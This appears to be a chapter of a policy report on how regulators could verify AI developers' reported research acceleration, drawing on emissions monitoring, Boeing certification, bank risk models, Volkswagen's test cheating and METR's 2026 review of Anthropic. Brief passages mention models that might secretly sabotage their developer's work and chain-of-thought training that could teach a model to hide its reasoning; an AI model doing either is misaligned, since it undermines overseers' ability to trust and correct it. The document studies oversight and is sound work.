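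The next year the agency sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of taxpayers. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, as one would expect if people had little room to hide the latter. This suggests that the gap in evasion isn't just due to the self-employed being less honest than wage earners. The gap may be even larger than the audits showed, because auditors can easily miss cash.

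Unlike auditors, employers and banks pass on numbers they already keep for their own business, and an employer that deducts wages from its taxable profits does not want to under-report them. For AI developers, the comparable third parties are the companies that rent them computers and sell them electricity. A developer would find it hard to report only half its computing use if the regulator had the bills. But these third parties are not always disinterested. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google DeepMind runs largely on its parent company's machines. Computing bills, like the spending measures, also do not measure acceleration.

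### Monitors in American power plants

The US Acid Rain Program shows that a company can run its own emissions monitors and still report fairly reliable figures if the monitoring rules are strict enough. Congress created the program in 1990 to cut sulfur dioxide from power plants. A plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits, so it saves money if its monitor reads low.

According to EPA (2021), most fossil-fuel plants must install and maintain monitors that measure their emissions continuously. The plants send the hourly data to the agency every quarter, and the agency publishes it. Three rules limit what a plant can gain from a bad monitor.

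The first is an accuracy test, which EPA requires when a plant installs a monitor and periodically afterwards. Testers take at least nine readings with an approved reference method while the monitor takes its own.

If the test shows that a monitor reads systematically low, the plant must also scale up its later readings to correct for the bias. For example, if the reference method averages 200 parts per million and the monitor averages 190, the plant multiplies them by 200/190, or about 1.05. A plant whose monitor reads too high cannot scale its readings down, so it has an incentive to fix the monitor.

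The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) treats missing data similarly. A plant whose sulfur dioxide monitor has worked at least 95% of the time can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours just before and after. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration it could emit for every missing hour. A plant therefore has little to gain by switching off its monitor on a day of high emissions. EPA reports that substituted values make up a fraction of a percent of the data.

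Plants passed 98.1% of the accuracy tests between January 1995 and June 1996, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data*. This is good evidence that the instruments worked, but weaker evidence that the plants reported honestly. A plant knows when the testers are coming and could behave differently for them, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during official tests. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2019) judged that the agency screened the data effectively but could do more to verify how the monitors performed.

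The same treatment of missing data would work well for AI. If a developer misses a required test one quarter, the rule could assume that its models improved at the fastest pace it had reported in the past two years. Developers would then lose by skipping a test they expected to show a large gain in capability.

### Chinese monitors and a satellite

China also required its large coal plants to install continuous monitors, which upload hourly readings to public websites. In July 2014 it lowered the sulfur dioxide limit for existing plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most places, and to 50 in certain crowded and heavily polluted "key regions".

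Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors' readings with those from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not influence. The satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide in an area, so they used only plants that accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometers. The table converts their logarithmic estimates to percentages.

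| Region | Limit after July 2014 | Change on plants' monitors | Change seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most places | 200 mg/m³ | Down 28% | Down 19% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | Down 40% | No change |

The monitors and the satellite both showed a real improvement where the new limit was within reach. Where it was very strict, the monitors showed a bigger improvement but the satellite showed none. Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, during which they said their pollution controls weren't working properly. Plants elsewhere showed no such pattern.

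Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Plants may instead have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, which would make the total misleading even if every reading was accurate. The key-region sample was also small, at 190 monthly observations, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 22% in the satellite data. Not all plants cheated, since the monitors showed plants in the key regions breaking the new limit about half the time.

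According to the study, fines for falsifying data had historically been lower than fines for exceeding the limit. This would explain much of the falsification. Suppose the fine is $1 million for excess emissions and $400,000 for false data. Unless the authorities impose both fines, a plant that exceeds the limit saves $600,000 by lying even if it is certain to be caught, so better measurement cannot remove the incentive to lie.

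An AI developer could run its most automated research on a computing cluster, or in an affiliate, that the measurer never sees, much like an unmonitored boiler. Before measuring anything, the measurer should therefore have a complete list of the developer's computers and check it against purchases and power bills.

### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. At Boeing, authorized representatives paid by the company confirm on the agency's behalf that designs meet its rules. These employees have excellent access to raw data, and they have expertise that a government agency would struggle to hire. But the arrangement fails if what they know never reaches the agency.

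Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a new software feature called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traced how the feature had passed certification.

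In 2013, an authorized representative, who was meant to act for the FAA, agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function. Boeing wanted this favorable wording, a clear case of understatement, to avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes.

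Boeing also had a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not disclose the result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that no rule required it to. So this part of the failure came from a gap in the disclosure rules, which a more independent representative might not have closed.

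Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff replied that the regulations need repair if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months. Their report comes from one political party, though it draws on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

Taking the work back from Boeing would not have fully solved the problem either, because a government measurer can be as reluctant to upset a company as a private one. The report describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company. In a draft internal survey, 43% of responding staff in the agency's safety organization thought it delegated too much to industry, and 49% didn't believe it would address safety concerns.

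A bipartisan House bill addressed the report's recommendations, according to *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

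But the law left the employees on the manufacturer's payroll. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions. An AI law that let a developer's own safety staff certify its research speed would have the same weakness, and would at least need to let those staff communicate directly with the regulator.

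### Conditions for reliable outside measurement

The four decisions don't all matter equally. American power plants choose, own and maintain their monitors, and the figures still seem reasonably good, but the plants can't withhold the hourly data from the regulator or avoid comparison with a reference method. Gujarat's old system had rotation, certification and the threat of disbarment, but nobody routinely repeated a reading, and it produced false readings. A drafter who can win only one argument should probably argue for repeat measurement by someone who doesn't want the developer's business.

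Who selects and pays the measurer matters more when the measurement requires judgment than when an instrument such as a gas analyzer takes it, because an auditor or certification engineer may well be hoping for a contract next year. Estimating AI research acceleration requires a great deal of judgment, as METR's work at Anthropic showed, so Gujarat's central pool is a better model than a monitor the company owns. A levy on all frontier developers could fund the pool, with the amount fixed in advance so that no developer can reduce it by being uncooperative.

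Outside measurement also depends on the other designs in this report. In Gujarat, it improved conduct only at plants that expected a serious penalty, and in China, the strictest limit apparently produced the least trustworthy data. A sharp threshold that triggers a very large obligation puts the same pressure on whoever does the measuring.

All these cases involved quantities with agreed units, such as sulfur dioxide and wages, so when two measurements differed widely, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied. AI regulators lack this advantage, because two honest teams could study the same developer and estimate its acceleration at 1.4x and 2.2x. Paying evaluators for agreement, as Gujarat did in its second year, would then encourage them to guess what the other team will report. A regulator could safely pay for accuracy on the inputs, such as computing totals, dates of internal release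 and scores on a fixed test, because a second team can reproduce them. For the acceleration estimate, it would do better to pay a flat fee and publish the method.

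## Outside measurement of AI research speed

AI research has nothing as systematic as Gujarat's repeat readings, but METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 came fairly close. METR's staff read the company's private figures, compared them with its public statements, and then made their own estimate.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, describes the threshold's two conditions as of July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The policy doesn't seem to require Anthropic to subtract the other causes, so a doubled rate could meet the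 threshold even if AI accounts for only part of the increase.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which differs slightly from the policy's comparison with an earlier period.

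METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

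The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2x. If the estimate was 1.97x and its error had a standard deviation of 0.3, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded 2x. Lowering the estimate to 1.85x, because Anthropic suspected it was too high, still leaves a chance of about 31%. Such a statement can also go out of date quickly. If acceleration doubles in a year, it rises from 1.97x to 2x in eight days, and Anthropic published its report a month after the date it covered.

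The threshold in Anthropic's own policy may have shaped the wording. Few people would describe 1.97 as "not yet 2" unless something depended on whether it reached 2. Anthropic had several true ways to describe its estimate, and it published one that kept the estimate below the threshold.

The wording may also have come from honest uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and the company believed its estimate was a little high. METR's team had started work at Anthropic on August 12, two days before the press covered the risk report. Whoever approved the wording could expect an outsider to compare the two versions, so deliberate deception would have been an odd choice.

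Both explanations could be true, since people who can't tell whether they are at 1.8x or 2.2x may still choose which possibility to mention based on a threshold. A regulator would struggle to call this understatement, because "less than 2" is consistent with a best estimate of 1.97. The regulator could only object to what the wording left out.

A drafter can avoid the dispute by requiring developers to file a central estimate, a range, and the probability that they are above each step of the schedule, rather than letting them answer only in relation to a threshold. The public and private versions of the filing would have to use the same figures. In Anthropic's case, a filing of "1.97x, with a 40% chance of exceeding 2x" would have left little to dispute.

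### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and stayed until October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In total, it did roughly half a year of one person's work. Besides the benchmark scores, staffing data and interviews described earlier, the team saw measures of each stage of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

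Most of the team estimated that Anthropic's recent pace was about twice the earlier pace, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent pace is about 29 points a year, based on a figure that LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) uses to replot METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. That implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

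That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how the difficulty of the index's tasks is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts solving them. Different assumptions produce METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

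Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores are also nearing the maximum on the benchmarks, which would tend to hide further gains. The published trend alone therefore can't show that the correct estimate is 2x rather than 1.4x. METR's team also relied on evidence that it was not allowed to publish.

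METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

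*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread the blogger nostalgebraist began that year, offers a rival explanation in response to METR's assessment. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that change to AI coding agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show only one such doubling, in late 2025, which may have come from the same training technique, adopted a year later.

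This fits METR's view that non-AI causes mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI was the main cause a year later. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so the public can't settle the disagreement. Under a law that counted only AI's part of the speed-up, a developer improving at twice its old pace would report 1.8x if AI caused 80% of the change and 1.2x if AI caused 20%.

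### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Readers must trust METR to have weighed the hidden evidence well. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers must also trust Anthropic to have supplied complete records. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. Anthropic may have had an innocent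 reason for dropping the check, but a regulator could hardly let a company cancel part of its own inspection.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This argument is strong for training methods but weaker for a single figure on algorithmic progress, from which a rival would learn that something worked but not what it was.

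The argument is even weaker for withholding the evidence from a government, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A reporting law could require developers to send the unredacted report to the regulator automatically. The Illinois audit law entitles the state only to a redacted copy.

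Published estimates also tend to be repeated without their qualifications. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without giving a range or mentioning that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If a law makes developers publish a figure, it should require the range to appear in the same sentence.

### How METR's terms changed

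METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times before this assessment, on different terms. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), examined whether Anthropic's models might secretly undermine the company's work. METR then reviewed the February 2026 report on automated research and later revised that review in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report.

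| Review | What METR worked from | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Private version of the report, an internal review, written answers and one structured staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and other private materials | Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the report |
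| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, and METR approved the final text |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

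A veto is worse for readers than a redaction because outsiders can't tell that anything is missing. If 70% of an evaluator's reviews are favorable and the company blocks half of the others, about 82% of the published reviews will be favorable. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and expected later work to have different ones. The right to disclose redactions, which METR had in November, is the better rule for a drafter to copy.

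In October 2025, METR also reviewed the redactions Anthropic had made to Anthropic's own report. It considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were valid, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. In November 2026, Anthropic instead redacted text that METR had written, so METR was no longer a neutral judge of whether the company had removed too much. A second evaluator with access to the full version could make that judgment.

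A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude them. METR thought the published evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

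In the 2025 review, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models, including one about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes bad reasoning there, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

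METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but this check takes little effort and would work well for acceleration figures. An evaluator could ask ten researchers for their best estimate of the company's research speed before they saw the official figure.

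### What public indices miss

A regulator with no team inside a developer has to rely mainly on public indices, which score released models and can detect large changes. Epoch AI tested several trend curves on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is also visible in the public version of Epoch's index.

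Public indices are less useful for telling a lasting change from a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one leap with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raises METR's estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Under the sloped schedule of $100 million per unit of acceleration, a developer would owe nothing if the regulator accepted the single-jump explanation, $63 million if it accepted dprkay's, and $90 million if it accepted METR's estimate.

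Models that a company never releases don't appear in a public index. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and didn't plan to release it. A developer that improves at 29 points a year and releases nothing for six months gains about 14 points that no public index records, or nearly a year's progress at the old pace. The hidden lead can be smaller. dprkay observes that two internal models on METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by less than two points, about three weeks of progress.

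An industry-wide average of research speed could also mislead, because it could rise without any developer speeding up if faster developers came to make up more of the total. This has happened with revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at 8x a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, and combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of the total.

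Well-informed outsiders also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If specialists thought 1.3x was about right, a regulator with only public data would have had little basis to challenge a developer that reported that figure.

### Who chose METR, who pays it and who checks it

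In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, to own no shares in the company they assess, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself chose METR and decides who meets them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, also had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but according to thezvi it had not done so.

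METR took no payment for the November assessment, so it had no fee to lose by reporting a high figure. But Anthropic gave it free tokens (use of its models), which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its operations therefore depend on developers to some degree, though probably a modest one. A levy on all developers could pay for the tokens instead.

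An evaluator's larger worry may be losing access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. A rule could bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing it, though this would make it harder to recruit people whom the companies also want to hire.

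None of this seems to have made METR lenient. It criticized the wording of its host's risk report and told readers how much of the evidence was missing. But METR is well known, and a company that shut it out would attract attention. A new evaluator with one large client might be more reluctant to criticize that client.

METR had very good access to raw data by the standards of outside evaluation, but Anthropic granted that access voluntarily and could limit it at any time. The weakest point is checking, because no second team has repeated METR's estimate and the redactions prevent readers from trying. In Gujarat, the engineers' second readings exposed the auditors' false ones.

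### Licensed verifiers and officials inside companies

Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme, a developer could not cancel a verifier's check midway or edit the report before the government saw it. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, so an evaluator that accepts no fee might be more independent than a licensed one.

Licensing also assumes that evaluators know what a good measurement looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that can be cleanly verified, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Cotra is writing about loss of control, but research speed has much the same problem, as METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x shows. If a license requires a single method, verifiers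 will agree more often, but they may agree on the wrong figure. A license could instead fix the inputs and require verifiers to publish results under several methods.

If governments stationed their own staff inside AI companies, the developers would not choose or pay those staff, or decide what they could read. The staff could also stay all year, which matters when research acceleration changes quickly. If acceleration doubles in a year, it rises by about 16% during an eleven-week assessment, so a developer at 2x when the evaluators arrive is at 2.3x when they leave.

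But officials can also defer to the companies they oversee, as FAA managers did when they overruled their own experts on Boeing. Governments would struggle to match AI companies' pay. Developers might also be less open with officials, who could pass a high figure for research speed to an agency with the power to block a release. That concern is plausible after the export-control order of June 2026.

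Officials and evaluators could divide the work. Officials would confirm inputs such as computing totals and the dates when staff first got each model, which requires persistence and legal authority more than rare expertise. Evaluators assigned by the regulator would estimate the acceleration, and a second team would read the unredacted evidence and publish its own estimate. Placing a team the size of METR's at each of five developers would require 12 or 13 people working all year, and doubling every team would raise the total to 25.

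## Checks and penalties for false reports

A second measurement that contradicts a developer's figure deters understatement only if the expected sanction exceeds what the developer saves by understating. In the earlier example, a developer saves $100 million by reporting just under 2x. The table shows how large the fine and other losses must be at three probabilities that the understatement is discovered and proved. It compares them with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

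| Chance of discovery and proof | Fine and other losses needed | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | 11 days |
| 20% | $500 million | 2.7 days |
| 50% | $200 million | 1.1 days |

No AI law in force requires developers to report an acceleration figure, but a legislature that added this requirement might well keep the existing penalties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. If a company would lose nothing else, that penalty can't deter a false report that saves it $100 million, even if discovery is certain.

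The daily fines in the two federal bills would deter false reports better if each day that a report stood uncorrected counted as a new violation. After a year, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would be $365 million, which is enough to deter a company if the chance of proving the violation is 50%, but not if it is 20%. The maximum under the AI Incident Reporting Act would be $730 million, which is enough at 20% but not at 5%.

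The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the ceiling lags behind a company's growth. Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). A fine in 2026 could therefore be at most about $138 million, which would deter false reporting that saves $100 million only if the chance of proving it were above 73%.

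The saving from under-reporting could also be much larger than $100 million. If reporting a high figure delayed a new model by 30 days, and the model would have added 10% to Anthropic's revenue, the delay would cost about $550 million. If the chance of proving a false report were 5%, the fine and other losses would have to exceed $11 billion to outweigh that saving.

### Why a larger fine is not enough

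The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government does not need to catch every offender if it punishes those it catches heavily enough. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) applies the same reasoning to banks. But a larger fine tends to make proof less likely, which weakens the case for simply writing an $11 billion fine into the statute.

A company with billions at stake will dispute what the measure means. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's own threshold has three conditions. The pace of progress must have doubled, with AI as a plausible cause. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company that measured 2.2x could accept the number and still deny meeting the threshold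 by arguing that hiring caused most of the gain or that the trend was about to flatten.

Well-informed people already disagree in good faith about this threshold, so a court would struggle to call either view a lie. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's public findings and concluded in early November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by July 15.

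Even a clearly wrong figure may be an honest mistake. Where a law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, as California's does, the regulator must show what the developer believed or why its belief was unreasonable. A developer facing a larger fine will hire more experts to defend its figure. If raising the fine and other losses from $500 million to $1 billion cuts the chance of proof from 20% to 10%, the expected sanction stays at $100 million.

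Regulators also hesitate to impose fines that could ruin a company, especially over a disputed difference of 0.2x. A $2 billion fine is four years' revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so the same fine would be about 1.5% of its available funds. A fixed fine also matters less as a developer grows. A $500 million fine would have equaled 40 days of Anthropic's average revenue in 2025, but less than three days' revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

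Setting the fine as a multiple of the cost avoided would partly address this. If the regulator expected to prove one false report in five, a developer that saved $100 million would owe $500 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would instead have set fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

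### Banks that estimated their own risk

The Basel traffic-light test penalizes a bank for too many exceptions, which are days when it loses more than it estimated, even without proof of intent. Begley and colleagues examined whether banks still understated their risk when capital was scarce. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

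An honest bank should have the same rate of exceptions however risky its trades are, so extra exceptions suggest that a bank is underestimating its risk rather than taking more of it. The study compared each bank with its own average and controlled for anything that affected all the banks in the same quarter, such as a market crash. A bank that began a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. The average was 0.54 per quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, such a bank was understating its risk by about 20%. The effect was more than three times as large in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

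Begley and colleagues attribute this to timing. A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately, when capital is expensive. It pays a penalty later, when capital may be cheap, or escapes the penalty altogether. AI developers racing one another face a similar choice. A few months without a waiting period could be worth more to a developer than the fine it pays two years later.

The penalty also seems to have deterred banks less once they had incurred much of it. Banks with four to eight exceptions over three quarters could expect extra scrutiny whatever they reported next. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. A drafter should therefore increase the penalty with each additional false report, so that a developer under investigation still has a reason to report honestly.

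This last comparison has only 24 observations in the group with more exceptions, and some of those banks may just have had bad models. The gap was about as wide among banks near the boundary, which makes that explanation less likely. But the researchers could only count exceptions and had no direct evidence of what the banks believed. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in loans that several banks shared, where the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

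*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) offers a cleaner comparison. From 2007, large German banks could set the capital they held against a loan using their own estimates of how likely the borrower was to default within a year. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its probability of default, with only one bank's estimate affecting how much capital that bank held.

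Banks whose capital requirements depended on their own estimates of a firm's default probability reported estimates 22% to 29% lower than other banks did for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

The banks also charged higher average interest on the loans whose capital requirements were based on the banks' own risk estimates, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. They understated risk mainly in new loans. They do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when supervisors approved a model, since supervisors might have noticed a sudden drop.

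Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Some low estimates could be accidental, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower may offer the best terms and win the loan. They also don't weigh the missing capital against any benefits of extra lending.

Supervisors had approved these models but still struggled to prove the models were biased, because they had hundreds to check, had too little data when they looked at each one separately, and couldn't see the interest rates. An AI regulator should ask for the equivalent numbers, which are the forecasts a developer uses to order chips, plan releases and hire staff. A developer that reports 1.4x to the regulator but budgets for 2x will have trouble explaining which was its best estimate.

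### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years despite the risk of very large penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, its engineers realized that they couldn't design a diesel engine that met stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and would still sell. They wrote software that recognized the driving pattern regulators had published for laboratory tests. The cars ran cleanly during tests, but on the road the software reduced the emissions controls and the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model year 2009 to 2016.

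The people who exposed Volkswagen's cheating weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesel cars were feasible, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's emissions center, CAFEE (2019). The center tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory from March to May 2013. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the American emissions standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

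The road tests showed that something was wrong, but not that Volkswagen had cheated. The company disputed the findings and carried out a voluntary recall that didn't fix the problem, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. Regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical faults. The engineers admitted to the software on September 3, 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

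Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. But if managers had put the chance of discovery and proof at 1%, the expected sanction would have been $200 million, or about $340 per car.

A published test is easy to cheat if the regulator never checks performance in ordinary use. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating. An AI developer could similarly keep its strongest internal model out of a scheduled test. The regulator should therefore hold back some test questions until the day of the test, and compare the scores with logs of what the models do in the developer's own research.

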